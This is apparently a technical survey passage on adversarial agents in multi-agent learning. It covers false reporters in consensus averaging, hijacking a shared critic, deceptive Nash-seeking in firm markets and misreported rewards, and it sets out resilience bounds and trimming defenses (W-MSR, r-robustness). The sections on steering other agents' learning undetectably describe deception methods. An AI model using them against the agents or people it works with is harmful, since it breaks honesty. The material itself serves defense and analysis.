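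The formula also applies to an agent whose value is fixed and correct. In this example, robot 1 is a beacon that always broadcasts the true value, 0, and one other robot always broadcasts 9. If the false reporter is robot 10, the eight honest robots average 4.5. If it is robot 2, every walk from robots 3 to 10 reaches it before the beacon, so all eight end at 9, which is twice the average error. In a fully connected network with one beacon and f false reporters, position no longer matters, and honest agents end a fraction f/(f + 1) of the way from the true value to the false one.

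### When agents also learn from their own rewards

Learning agents have another source of information, because each one's own rewards keep pulling its estimate back. Suppose that the honest agents' rewards point, on average, to the value b. In each round an honest agent first moves a fraction α of the way towards the value that its own rewards suggest, then averages. With h honest agents and f false reporters that always send z, all in range of each other and with equal weights, the honest agents settle at

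y = b + (z − b) · f/(f + αh).

The table gives the last factor, which is the share of the distance to the false value that they end up travelling.

| Learning step α | 1 false reporter among 5 agents | 1 among 100 | 10 among 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 2% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 71% | 9% | 53% |
| 0.01 | 96% | 50% | 92% |
| 0.001 | 99.6% | 91% | 99% |

If agents learn with step size α, one false reporter influences the equilibrium as much as 1/α honest agents. When α is 0.01, it takes 100 honest agents to keep a single false reporter from moving the equilibrium more than halfway to the false value.

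Designers often make the learning step α shrink over time. Rewards are noisy, and a constant step keeps the estimates fluctuating, whereas steps that shrink towards zero slowly enough let the noise average out, so an honest network can find the exact answer. But the averaging weights do not shrink, so the false reporter's influence stays the same while the influence of the honest agents' own rewards fades. In the formula, the false reporter's share rises to 100% as α goes to zero. Sundaram and Gharesifard (2016), in *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes*, prove this for agents that each have a private cost function and try to minimise the average cost. If the steps shrink to zero and one agent holds its value fixed, all the others converge to that value, provided that its messages can reach them directly or through other agents.

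With a constant step size, honest agents settle between their own value and the false one, and a small step leaves them close to the false one. Ying and Sayed (2014), in *Information Exchange and Learning Dynamics over Weakly-Connected Adaptive Networks*, study agents that learn with constant steps from a continuous stream of data. Some groups, such as malicious agents, send information but never use what comes back. The paper proves that the receiving agents end close to a weighted average of the senders' results, whatever their own data suggest, with a mean-square error proportional to the step size. The table shows a similar pattern: when α is small, the fraction of the distance left between the honest agents and the false value is roughly proportional to α. Larger steps give an agent's own data more influence but make its estimates noisier.

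An agent can also be permanently pulled towards its own starting value. In Ghaderi and Srikant's model, an agent gives each neighbour a weight of 1 and its own starting value a weight of K, then scales the weights to add up to 1. If all agents hear each other and f of them report the same false value, the honest agents move on average f/(f + K) of the way from their starting values to the false one, however many honest agents there are. With K = 1 and one false reporter, they move halfway on average. This pull limits the damage only if the starting values are already useful, which they rarely are at the beginning of training.

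### How agents learn with a shared critic

In actor-critic learning, each agent has an actor, which is its policy, and a critic, which is its estimate of the long-run reward from each situation. Zhang and colleagues extended this method to agents with private rewards in *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (2018), where agents average their critics but not their policies. Figura and colleagues attack a version in which every agent repeats these steps:

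1. It observes the new situation, the actions that all agents have just taken, and its own private reward r.
2. It adjusts λ, the parameters of its estimate of the team's average reward, so that the estimate comes slightly closer to r.
3. It adjusts v, the parameters of its critic V. To do so, it computes the error δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), where s and s′ are the old and new situations and γ discounts future rewards, and changes v slightly to reduce it.
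4. It adjusts its policy. It computes a second error, Δ, which has the estimated team reward in place of r. If Δ is positive, the action it took becomes more likely, and if Δ is negative, less likely.
5. It sends λ and v to its neighbours and takes its next action.
6. It applies consensus averaging to λ and v.

Steps 2 and 3 bias each agent's estimates towards its own reward, and step 6 corrects this by mixing in everyone else's estimates. The private reward r does not appear in step 4, so an honest agent's rewards influence its policy only through estimates that other agents also shape. Controlling those estimates is therefore enough to control the policy.

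*A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another version by Zhang and colleagues, in which the critic estimates a value for each combination of a situation and all agents' actions. Figura and colleagues note that their analysis extends easily to this version.

### What one adversary does to the shared critic

The adversary follows steps 1 to 5 and skips step 6. It tries to maximise its own reward, which it can make up, and its estimates describe only that reward. It does not have to invent any parameters, because it sends the honest agents its actual estimates, which they treat as estimates of the team's reward.

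The first of the paper's two theorems holds all policies fixed and follows the estimates. It establishes that the λ and v of every agent converge, with probability one, to the values that the adversary would have learned alone. For λ, the limit is the only solution of

FᵀD(Rʲ − Fλ) = 0.

Here Rʲ lists the adversary's average reward for each combination of a situation and actions, F lists the features agents use to calculate their estimates, and D records how often each combination occurs. The solution is the best fit to the adversary's reward. Without an attack, the same equation has the team's average reward in place of Rʲ, as Lee and Panagou set out in their 2026 paper. Neither the honest agents' rewards nor their number appears in the limit, so four honest agents and 4,000 would end with the same estimates if they followed the same policies and met the theorem's conditions.

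The proof resembles the argument for an agent whose estimates never change. The adversary learns at first, but it learns like a single agent without neighbours, and its estimates settle. Because the learning steps shrink, these estimates eventually hardly move, and repeated averaging brings the other agents' estimates to the same values.

The second theorem lets the policies change, but more slowly than the estimates. The policies converge to a point where, according to the agents' estimates, small changes no longer improve the adversary's objective. This point is only a local maximum, and because the estimates are simplified, it can be some way from the adversary's true optimum.

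Whether this learned equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the true game depends on which reward the adversary invents. In a team version of the meeting game, if the adversary invents a reward for crowds in the south-west corner, the others learn to gather there. This is a Nash equilibrium of the true game because none of them gains by leaving alone. If the adversary instead invents a reward for standing away from all four corners, the others learn policies that are not an equilibrium of the true game.

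The theorems rest on several assumptions:

- There is exactly one adversary, with a well-defined objective, and it sends all its neighbours the same values.
- All agents calculate their estimates as weighted sums of the same features.
- Rewards have a limit, and every policy gives every action some probability.
- The network is connected on average, and the learning steps shrink at suitable rates.

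The formula for several unmoving agents suggests that, with more than one adversary, each honest agent should end up maximising a weighted average of the adversaries' rewards, with weights that depend on the honest agent's position in the network. This is because, while policies are fixed, the limiting estimates are proportional to the rewards they are based on. Figura and colleagues do not prove this result for multiple adversaries. In a fully connected network with equal weights, all honest agents would maximise the same mixture. In other networks, agents close to different adversaries would maximise different mixtures.

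### What the simulations measured

Figura and colleagues tested the attack with five agents on a 6×6 grid. Each agent has its own target square and loses more reward the farther it is from that square and the more agents it collides with. Each agent receives the others' values, and the honest agents give each of the five values a weight of 1/5. Training lasts 200 episodes of up to 1,000 steps, and each episode starts from random positions. The five positions can combine in about 60.5 million ways, so the agents use neural networks for their policies and estimates.

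Without an adversary, all five agents learned nearly optimal policies and reached their targets. When one agent skipped the averaging step, only that agent reached its target, and the other four earned much less than before. The estimates of the team reward converged in both cases, but more slowly with the adversary.

The result fits the theorems, but it is weaker evidence for them than it looks. The adversary's reward depends only on its own position and its collisions, so honest agents that maximise this reward have no reason to go anywhere in particular, except out of the adversary's way. The theorems therefore predict that these agents will fail to reach their targets, but agents whose learning had broken down would fail too. A task in which the adversary needs the other agents' active help would separate the two explanations.

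The simulation also covers only one small task, one fully connected network and one adversary that sends everyone the same values. The theorems are for linear estimates, so the simulation is the paper's only support for its claims about neural networks. It does not show how the damage varies with population size or the adversary's position.

Lee and Panagou (2026) tested the same undefended algorithm on a different task, with constant learning steps. Ten agents had to arrange themselves in a circle around a landmark. All of them were honest, but an attacker added a positive offset to the parameters in one or two of the messages sent over links to or from a particular agent. Over 10,000 episodes and five random seeds, the agents settled at visibly lower rewards than without the attack, even with one corrupted link.

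A simple calculation shows why one link can matter so much. Suppose that N agents average in a way that preserves the overall mean, and that one message arrives with the same offset c added in every round and has a weight of w. Each round raises the mean by wc/N, while learning pulls it back by a fraction α of its error. The two balance when the error is wc/(Nα). With ten agents, a weight of 0.1 and a learning step of 0.01, the error equals the full offset c. If the step shrinks towards zero, the error grows without limit, unlike the error from an unmoving agent, which stops at the false value. (The attack in the test scales its offset to the size of the parameters and caps it at 1, so the calculation gives only a rough idea of it.)

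### A false reporter that follows the averaging rule

Sundaram and Gharesifard show that one adversary can lead everyone to any answer it likes and remain undetected. This holds for any algorithm that always finds the best answer when all agents are honest, if the agents' private cost functions can be practically any convex (bowl-shaped) functions. The adversary follows every step of the algorithm but pretends to have a different cost function. Nobody can detect this, because an honest agent could have had that function. Trying to catch agents that never respond to their neighbours is therefore not enough.

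For example, suppose each agent has a private target and the team wants to minimise the average squared distance to all the targets. The best answer is then the average of the targets. If four honest agents have targets that average 5, a fifth can move the answer to 10 by acting as if its target were 30. With 99 honest agents whose targets also average 5, it would have to act as if its target were 505.

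Such extreme claims are possible only if private targets can take any value. If everyone knows that targets lie between 0 and 10, a false reporter that follows the averaging rule can claim at most 10. One such claim moves the answer from 5 to 6 among five agents, and to 5.05 among 100. Ten false reporters among 100 move it to 5.5. With a known range and enforced averaging, the damage is proportional to the share of false reporters, whereas a single agent that refuses to average can eventually determine the whole population's estimate. But averaging is hard to enforce when rewards are private, because other agents cannot check how much of a change in an agent's estimates came from its own learning.

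*On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks* (2024) proves that if some agents are Byzantine, no algorithm can recover the correct value estimates for the plain average of the honest agents' rewards. A weighted average of those rewards is an easier goal, but with h honest agents and f Byzantine ones, no algorithm can guarantee that more than h − f of the honest agents have nonzero weight. For example, with 90 honest agents and 10 Byzantine ones, the rewards of up to 10 honest agents may have zero weight.

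In *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Figura, Lin and colleagues (2021) accept an approximate result of this kind and use trimming to limit the influence of false estimates. They also point out that a false reporter acts in the same environment as everyone else. It can block a corridor or occupy a target square, which lowers the honest agents' rewards even if they ignore all its messages.

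## Estimating how far misreported actions and payoffs move a Nash equilibrium

When agents report only their actions to one another, each keeps its own goals, so a false report can harm an honest agent only by making it respond to an action the reporter isn't taking. How far this moves the equilibrium depends on how strongly the agents respond to each other. For a large class of games, a short calculation gives an upper bound on the shift.

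### How players estimate actions they cannot see

In Gadjov and Pavel's setting, each player wants to minimise a cost that depends on everyone's actions, but sees only a few of those actions. It therefore keeps a list of estimates of every player's action, including its own. Typically, the players repeatedly exchange lists, average the lists they receive with their own, and then change their own actions slightly in the direction that would lower their costs if the estimates were right.

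Let xⁱ be player i's list and yⁱʲ the list that player j sends to player i. A truthful player i meets the two conditions if it believes what it is told, so that xⁱ = yⁱʲ for every neighbour j it hears from, and reports what it believes, so that yʲⁱ = xⁱ for every neighbour j it sends to.

If every player meets these conditions, and messages can travel from each player to all the others, the result is the Nash equilibrium. An adversarial player drops the second condition and relaxes the first. Its estimates must still match its neighbours' messages about other players' actions, but they need not match messages about its own actions, because the neighbours may be repeating its lie.

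A player counts as truthful if it reports what it believes, so a truthful player deceived by a false reporter will pass on the false estimate. In one of Gadjov and Pavel's examples, a player hears about a distant player through two neighbours, one truthful and one adversarial, and has no obvious way to tell which message to believe.

### A lie between two firms

Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. If one firm produces x, the other's best response is (12 − x)/2. When both report truthfully, each produces 4, the price is 4, and each earns 16.

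Now suppose that firm 1 always reports an output of 8. Firm 2 believes it and produces (12 − 8)/2 = 2. Firm 1 knows firm 2's true output, so it produces (12 − 2)/2 = 5. The price is 12 − 7 = 5, which gives firm 1 a profit of 25 and firm 2 a profit of 10. Learning stops there because each firm is already choosing its best response to the output it believes the other produces. But this is not a Nash equilibrium of the true game, since firm 2 could earn 12.25 by producing 3.5.

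| Firm 1 reports | Firm 2 produces | Firm 1 produces | Price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| 4 (the truth) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 8 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 10 |
| 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 36 | 0 |

A report of 12 drives firm 2 out of the market and gives firm 1 a monopoly. Firm 1 gains from a false report only because it does not have to produce the amount it reports. If it really produced 8, the price would fall to 2 and it would earn 16, the same as before. The most it could earn by announcing an output and then producing it is 18, at an output of 6.

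### What an unexpected payoff reveals

When firm 1 reports an output of 8, firm 2 expects a price of 12 − 8 − 2 = 2 but sees 5, so it knows the report is false. It can also work out that firm 1 actually produces 12 − 2 − 5 = 5, because firm 1's output is the only unknown.

With a third firm in the market, each firm has to infer two unknown outputs from one price. Suppose that firm 3's two rivals report outputs that add up to 9, but firm 3 can infer from the price that they produce 6 between them. Firm 3 then knows that at least one rival lied but not which, because either may have overstated its output by 3, or both may have overstated theirs by less.

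In this market, firm 3 can ignore its rivals' reports, because its best response depends only on their total output, which it can work out from the price. Drones in a formation can't do the same, because each drone's cost depends on the individual positions of several others, which can't be worked out from a single number.

An agent cannot always detect even a single lie from its payoff. Suppose a drone should stay 10 metres behind another and its penalty is the square of its error. The penalty is then the same at 9 metres as at 11. If the drone is 9 metres away and a false report puts the distance at 11, the penalty matches the report, so the drone moves closer when it should fall back. It can detect the mismatch only after it has moved. Random variation can also hide a lie. If the price in the two-firm market regularly fluctuated by 3 or more, firm 2 would need many observations to be sure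 that something was wrong.

### An upper limit on the movement

Gadjov and Pavel assume that the game is strongly monotone, which leads to a simple limit on the damage. Let F(x) be the list of every player's gradient, meaning how fast its cost rises as it increases its own action, when the actions are x. The game is strongly monotone with constant μ > 0 if, for any two sets of actions x and z,

(F(x) − F(z))·(x − z) ≥ μ‖x − z‖²,

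where the dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖·‖ is ordinary distance. Roughly speaking, each player's incentives depend more on its own action than on everyone else's.

At the true equilibrium x*, no player can lower its cost by a small change, so F(x*) = 0. With false reports, learning settles at some other point x̂, where the gradients that the players calculate are zero. If e is the list of errors in those gradients, the true gradients at that point are F(x̂) = −e. Putting both points into the definition gives

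μ‖x̂ − x*‖² ≤ (F(x̂) − F(x*))·(x̂ − x*) = −e·(x̂ − x*) ≤ ‖e‖ ‖x̂ − x*‖.

Dividing by μ‖x̂ − x*‖ leaves

‖x̂ − x*‖ ≤ ‖e‖/μ.

The equilibrium therefore moves by at most the error in the players' gradients divided by the monotonicity constant. The same bound holds if each player must choose its action from a fixed range.

In the two-firm example, the gradients of the firms' costs (their negated profits) are 2x₁ + x₂ − 12 and x₁ + 2x₂ − 12, and μ is 1. Firm 1 makes no error. Firm 2 calculates a gradient of 8 + 4 − 12 = 0 when the true one is 5 + 4 − 12 = −3, so the total error is 3 and the limit is 3/1 = 3. The outputs move from (4, 4) to (5, 2), a distance of √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24. An error of the same size would reach the limit only if it pushed one firm's output up and the other's down by equal amounts.

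Gadjov and Pavel assume that the gradients change by at most L for each unit of distance between two sets of actions, so the equilibrium must also move by at least ‖e‖/L. In the example, L is 3 and the minimum movement is 1.

To use the upper limit, a defender needs to know the largest misstatement that a receiver would accept, how strongly a misstatement affects the receiver's gradient, and μ. If no player's gradient is wrong by more than ε, then ‖e‖ is at most ε√N for N players, and the root-mean-square change in the players' actions is at most ε/μ, regardless of N. The calculation assumes that the false reporter chooses its own action in its own interest. If it also acts against its interest to disrupt the others, its own gradient at x̂ is not zero and must be included in e.

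The limit applies to the change in actions, not to the change in payoffs, and in the example firm 2's profit fell from 16 to 10. The limit also requires a game with a single equilibrium, because strong monotonicity rules out F being zero at two different points. It therefore doesn't apply to the meeting game, which has more than one equilibrium.

### Bounded and unbounded reports

In large populations, agents often respond to the average of the actions that others report. As with averaged rewards, a range check limits the error. If an agent averages n reports once, and every report must lie within a range of width R, then f false reports can change the average by at most fR/n. Without a range check, one false report can cause an error of any size.

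The equilibrium can move further than this first error suggests, because honest agents also respond to each other's responses. Suppose that 101 delivery robots choose speeds between 0 and 10 km/h. Each would prefer 5 km/h but also wants to keep up with the others, so it aims for

(1 − b) · 5 + b · (the average speed the others report),

where b is between 0 and 1, and its cost is half the squared difference between this speed and its own. If a share s of the reports that each honest robot receives falsely gives the speed z, the honest robots settle at

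5 + (z − 5) · bs/(1 − b + bs).

The table shows how far they move towards the false speed, as a share of the distance.

| Weight on others' speed, b | 1 false report in 100 | 10 in 100 | 50 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 9% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 47% | 82% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 91% | 98% |

When b is 0.5, one robot that falsely reports 10 km/h raises the honest robots' speed to 5.05 km/h, and ten raise it to 5.45 km/h. With one false reporter, half of the increase comes directly from the false report, and the rest comes from the honest robots speeding up to match each other. If receivers accept any number, one robot can raise all the others' speed to 10 km/h by reporting 510 km/h.

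The monotonicity constant of this game is 1 − b, so the upper limit rises steeply as b approaches 1. At b = 0.99, one false reporter moves the honest robots halfway to the false speed, almost as if they were repeatedly averaging with an agent that never moves. A population that strongly values acting alike can therefore tolerate far fewer false reporters than one that values it little, even with the same range check.

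Population size offers no such protection if payoffs depend on a total rather than an average. With ten firms in the market described earlier, truthful reporting gives each a profit of 1.19. A single firm that reports an output of 12 convinces the other nine that they can't profit by producing anything. They produce nothing, and the false reporter earns the monopoly profit of 36. A range check helps only if the limit is close to what one firm can actually produce.

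### Misleading a rival through its exploration signal

In the price market that Tang and colleagues study, a firm can deceive its rival without sending a message, by copying the small price variations from which the rival learns. Firm i sets the price uᵢ + a·sin(ωᵢt), a base price plus a small wave with its own frequency. It multiplies its profit by its own wave and averages the result over time. The effects of the other firm's wave average out because its frequency is different, and the firm can use what remains to determine whether a higher base price would increase its profit.

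A deceiver that knows the victim's frequency adds δ times the victim's wave to its own price. If J₁ is the victim's cost (its profit with a minus sign), x₁ its price and x₂ the deceiver's, the victim's estimate of its gradient changes from

∂J₁/∂x₁ to ∂J₁/∂x₁ + δ ∂J₁/∂x₂.

The deceiver's own estimate remains correct. The deceiver slowly adjusts δ until its profit reaches its chosen target. Tang and colleagues use the term "deceptive Nash equilibrium" for the point where the prices settle. This point is often, but not always, a Nash equilibrium of the distorted game.

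In the paper's example, buyers always buy 100 units in total, each unit costs either firm 30 to make, and buyers prefer the victim's product unless it is much more expensive. The simulated deceiver aimed for a profit of 1,000. The other rows of the table follow from the paper's formulas.

| δ | Victim's price | Deceiver's price | Victim's profit | Deceiver's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 40 | 35 | 750 | 125 |
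| 0 (no deception) | 43.3 | 36.7 | 889 | 222 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 40 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 0.79 | 58.3 | 44.1 | 828 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 70 | 50 | 0 | 2,000 |

The upper limit on movement applies to this attack too. At a target of 1,000, the error in the victim's gradient is about 112 and μ is 5, so the prices can move by at most 22.4, and they move by 16.7.

Tang and colleagues prove that the deceiver can reach any positive profit in this market, but the result depends on buyers purchasing 100 units whatever the price. For profit targets above 2,000, the formulas give the victim negative sales, so the claim has no practical meaning there. Higher targets also bring δ closer to 1.5, where learning becomes unstable, and prices must start closer to the deceptive equilibrium to reach it.

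Other games limit the deceiver more strictly. In another of the paper's two-player examples, the deceiver's cost is 0.5 at the true equilibrium, and deception cannot bring it below −4.83. A deceiver that aims for a lower cost than this may destabilise both players' learning.

Some games are immune to this method. If the victim's gradient and the false term added to it are zero at exactly the same combinations of actions, the false term does not change where the victim settles. Tang and colleagues give an example in which a designer makes a game immune by changing only how the victim's cost depends on the deceiver's action, a change that does not move the true equilibrium. But no choice of parameters makes their price market immune.

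Tang, Krstic and Poveda (2025), in *Deception in Oligopoly Games via Adaptive Nash Seeking Systems*, extend the method to markets with any number of firms, whose waves may differ in size as well as frequency, so a deceiver must know both. In their simulation of three firms, one firm reaches its profit target by deceiving only one of its two rivals. A deceiver's influence depends on δ multiplied by how desirable buyers find its product, so a popular firm can mislead a rival more easily. Learning is guaranteed to stay stable if the combined size of the deceivers' δ values is below 1, and it may stay stable at higher values.

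The attack is harder, but still possible, if firms experiment at random instead of in regular waves. In *Stochastic Real-Time Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking for Games with Quadratic Payoffs* (Tang, Krstic and Poveda, 2025), the deceiver can't predict the victim's variations from a known frequency, so it has to measure them as they happen. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (2026) covers agents that learn in separate rounds and observe only the cost of what they tried. The deceiver must obtain the victim's signal before the round's costs are known. The bias depends on how closely the intercepted signal is correlated with the victim's actual variation, and it disappears if the two are uncorrelated. With regular waves, the effect is proportional to the cosine of the deceiver's timing error, so it vanishes when the error reaches a quarter of a cycle and reverses beyond that.

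### Lying about one's own rewards

An agent can also mislead others about what it wants. *Inception* (McMahan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies two players, an attacker and a victim. The attacker knows both players' rewards, while the victim knows its own but has only a report of the attacker's rewards. The victim uses this report to predict what a rational opponent would do, then chooses its best response to that prediction.

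In their example, the victim chooses between U and D while the attacker chooses between L and R.

| | Attacker plays L | Attacker plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Victim plays U | Victim 0, attacker 5 | Victim 1, attacker 0 |
| Victim plays D | Victim 1, attacker 0 | Victim 0, attacker 0 |

With the true rewards, the victim expects L and plays D, so the victim earns 1 and the attacker earns 0. If the attacker pretends to have rewards that always favour R, the victim expects R and plays U. The attacker then plays L and earns 5, while the victim earns 0. This outcome is not an equilibrium, because the victim would switch to D if it knew the attacker was playing L.

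Finding a good lie of this kind is easy. For each of its actions, the attacker works out how the victim would best respond if it believed that action was always the attacker's best, and then calculates the most the attacker could earn against that response. The attacker lies about the action that gives the highest amount. McMahan and colleagues prove that the method also works efficiently in games with many steps, if the attacker starts from the last step and works backwards. The method only searches lies that present one course of action as always best, so a more complicated lie might earn the attacker more.

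The attack relies on the victim responding rationally to a false report. The victim must believe the report and assume, as standard multi-agent learning methods do, that the attacker will act on the rewards in it. A victim can protect itself by ignoring the report and choosing the policy with the best guaranteed result, but it then earns less than it would with a truthful attacker. In the example, it would play U and D with equal probability, which guarantees it 0.5 instead of 1. The attacker could still play L and earn 2.5 on average. If the game is repeated, the victim can also compare the report with the attacker's play and see that an opponent who supposedly prefers R keeps playing L.

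### When lying pays

A self-interested deceiver chooses its best response to what the others really do, so a small change in its own action makes almost no difference to its payoff. Whether it benefits from a small lie therefore depends on how the lie changes the victim's action. In the two-firm output market, the deceiver benefits when the victim produces less, so it gains by overstating its own output and loses by understating it. In the price market, the deceiver benefits when the victim raises its price. With δ at −0.5, the victim lowers its price instead, and the deceiver's profit falls from 222 to 125.

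The same reasoning explains why a lie sometimes helps the victim. The victim also starts close to its best response, so a small mistake barely lowers its profit, and the deceiver's reaction to that mistake matters more. In the output market, firm 1 reacts to firm 2's lower output by producing more, which hurts firm 2. In the price market, the deceiver reacts to the victim's higher price by raising its own, which sends some customers back to the victim. Both firms earn more than they would without deception as long as the deceiver's target is between 222 and 889, and only the buyers lose. The victim may see its profit rise and suspect nothing, so watching for falling payoffs among honest agents is not a reliable way to detect false information.

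When several agents lie, their lies can undermine each other. Suppose both firms in the output market report the same false figure r, and each believes the other. Each produces 6 − r/2, and the price is r. Each firm earns 16 if both tell the truth, 18 if both report 6, 16 if both report 8, and nothing if both report 12, because they then produce nothing. In the price market, Tang and colleagues simulate two firms that deceive each other with targets of 1,200 and 1,800. Both reach their targets, compared with 889 and 222 without deception, by raising prices to about 70 and 56.

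Agents with a common goal have much less reason to lie. In the meeting game, an agent that sends the others to an empty corner has to go there too or lose its own reward, and it gains nothing if all the corners are equally good. False reports here are more likely to come from faults or hostile agents, and neither is limited to reports that raise the sender's reward. A defender should therefore calculate the upper limit on how far the equilibrium can move from the largest false report that receivers would accept, even if no self-interested agent would make it.

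## Calculating how many false reporters a network can tolerate

When agents average every value they hear, one neighbour that never changes its value can eventually bring all the others to that value. The usual remedy is for each agent to trim the most extreme values before averaging. The number of false reporters the network can then tolerate depends mainly on who hears whom, so a designer can often calculate it before learning starts. The calculation applies to numbers that agents average, such as value estimates, but not to whole policies that they copy.

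### Trimming, step by step

LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analyse the standard version, called W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced). The designer first chooses F, the largest number of false reporters to allow for. In every round, each honest agent then does the following:

1. It sorts the values that its neighbours have sent.
2. Of the values above its own, it discards the F highest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
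3. Of the values below its own, it discards the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
4. It replaces its value with a weighted average of its own value and those that remain.

Suppose an agent holds the value 5 and has seven neighbours, and F is 2. Five honest neighbours send 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8, and two false ones send 6.5 and 100. The agent discards the two highest values above its own, 8 and 100, and the only two below it, 3 and 4. It then averages 5, 6, 6.5 and 7 with equal weights and moves to 6.125. If it had averaged all eight values, it would have moved to 17.4.

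The agent kept the false 6.5, but that value could do little harm. An agent keeps a false value above its own only if it has discarded F others that were at least as high. At most F neighbours are false, and one of them sent the value the agent kept, so at least one of the discarded values came from an honest neighbour. The false value therefore lies between the agent's own value and an honest neighbour's. The same argument works in reverse for values below the agent's own.

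Sundaram and Gharesifard use this to prove that the outcome of trimming is a weighted average of honest values alone if each honest agent has at least 2F + 1 neighbours. In the example, 6.5 is halfway between 5 and 8, so it has the same effect as half a 5 and half an 8. False reporters can change how much each honest value counts, but they cannot move the outcome outside the range of honest values.

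This protection disappears if F is too low. Suppose F is 2, but three neighbours send 100 and the honest ones send 3, 4, 6 and 7. The agent discards only two of the three false values and moves to 29.5. The procedure does not detect the third false reporter.

### Why many neighbours are not enough

Trimming keeps honest values within their starting range on any network, as long as no honest agent has more than F false neighbours. It does not always bring them to agreement. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight agents in two groups of four. Each agent hears the other three in its own group and two in the other group. Suppose one group starts at 0, the other starts at 10, and F is 2. An agent at 0 hears 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, discards both tens and stays at 0. The agents at 10 likewise discard both zeros, so no agent ever changes its value, although none has sent a false one.

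Larger groups can make the mismatch more extreme. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) describes two groups of equal size in which every agent hears its whole group and exactly one agent from the other. With 100 agents, everyone has 50 neighbours, and splitting the network would require removing 50 agents. Yet trimming with F = 1 is enough to stop the groups from ever agreeing, because each agent discards the only outside value it hears.

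Other algorithms could tolerate many more false reporters on the same network. If false reporters must send everyone the same message, some algorithms tolerate F of them whenever at least 2F + 1 separate routes connect every pair of agents, which would allow 24 false reporters among these 100 agents. But these algorithms require each agent to know about routes through the network beyond its own neighbours, which is unrealistic for a large population or one whose agents move around.

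Populations can easily form such groups while they learn. Halfway through the meeting game, for example, half of the robots may be in the north-east corner and half in the south-west, with only a few links between them. If the robots average value estimates, trimming would preserve the disagreement between the two groups.

### r-robustness and the number it gives

A network's tolerance for false reporters depends on whether some individual agent hears from enough agents outside its group, which r-robustness measures. A network is r-robust if, for any two groups that don't overlap, at least one contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside its group. The two groups need not include every agent. The eight-agent network above is 2-robust but not 3-robust, and the 100-agent one is only 1-robust.

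If the network is (2F + 1)-robust and each honest agent has at most F false neighbours, trimming brings the honest agents to agreement. Among the honest agents with values close to the highest and those with values close to the lowest, at least one has 2F + 1 or more neighbours outside its own group. At most F of those neighbours are false, so at least F + 1 are honest. If the agent is in the high group, these honest neighbours have lower values. The agent discards at most F low values, so it keeps at least one of theirs, which pulls its own value down. This repeats until the gap between the groups closes. LeBlanc and colleagues prove the result both for false reporters that send everyone the same message and for Byzantine ones. Sundaram and Gharesifard extend it to honest agents that also learn from their own costs.

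Slightly less robustness is not always enough. Suppose F is 1 and an agent has only two neighbours, one of them false. The false neighbour repeats the agent's own value, and the agent discards the honest neighbour's value as extreme, so the agent's value never changes. For every F, LeBlanc and colleagues build a 2F-robust network in which agents get stuck like this.

In a complete network, every agent hears every other. Its robustness is half the number of agents, rounded up, and no network of the same size can have more. This gives the following counts:

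- **Seven agents.** The network is 4-robust. F = 1 requires 3-robustness and F = 2 requires 5-robustness, so the condition guarantees tolerance of one false reporter.
- **Ten agents.** The network is 5-robust, exactly what F = 2 requires.

For large complete networks, the condition allows just under a quarter of the population to be false.

### Exact limits for the whole network

The (2F + 1) condition is sufficient but often stricter than necessary. LeBlanc and colleagues give exact conditions for the case where F is the maximum number of false reporters in the whole network. These conditions depend on whether a false reporter can send different messages to different neighbours.

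If it can, trimming succeeds exactly when the network that remains after removing the false reporters is (F + 1)-robust. In a complete network of n agents, n − F honest agents remain, and half of that number, rounded up, must be at least F + 1, so n ≥ 3F + 1.

If false reporters must send everyone the same message, the exact condition is (F + 1, F + 1)-robustness. A network is (r, s)-robust if, for every two non-overlapping groups, either every member of one group has at least r neighbours outside it, or at least s agents across the two groups have at least r neighbours outside their own group. The second number is needed because an attacker who can corrupt F agents will choose the few that connect the groups. If at least F + 1 agents have enough outside neighbours, at least one of them is honest. A complete network of n agents meets this condition if F is less than n/2.

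| Complete network | Guaranteed by (2F + 1)-robustness | Exact limit, different messages | Exact limit, same message to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 agents | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 agents | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 100 agents | 24 | 33 | 49 |

False reporters do more harm when they can send different messages to different agents. Suppose a network has seven agents, three of them false, F is 3, and the four honest agents hold 0, 0, 10 and 10. The false reporters send 0 to the agents at 0 and 10 to the agents at 10. Each honest agent then hears only two values that differ from its own, discards both and keeps its value, so the two pairs never agree. If the false reporters must send everyone 0, the agents at 10 hear five zeros, can discard only three, and start to move toward 0. The honest agents then reach agreement on 0, the value that the false reporters chose.

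The middle limit is the same as in classical Byzantine agreement, where computers must agree on a decision even though some of them may lie. Without digital signatures, agreement is possible only if fewer than a third of them are faulty. In a complete network, trimming therefore tolerates as many Byzantine agents as far more elaborate methods do. In networks with fewer links, it is at a disadvantage because it requires robustness, which is a stronger condition than having enough separate routes. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) describes this stronger requirement as the trade-off for an algorithm that is practical to compute.

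Choosing the highest permitted F also has a drawback. With seven agents and F = 3, an agent whose value is in the middle discards everything it receives.

### Rings, sparse networks and networks that grow

No ring of four or more agents can tolerate even one false reporter. Each agent has two neighbours, so in any two separate pairs of adjacent agents, every member has only one neighbour outside its pair. The ring is therefore only 1-robust, and trimming with F = 1 can fail even when everyone is honest. No other averaging rule can solve this. LeBlanc and colleagues note that F adversaries can disrupt agreement whenever 2F or fewer separate routes connect two agents. In a ring, only two routes connect any two agents, so one adversary is enough.

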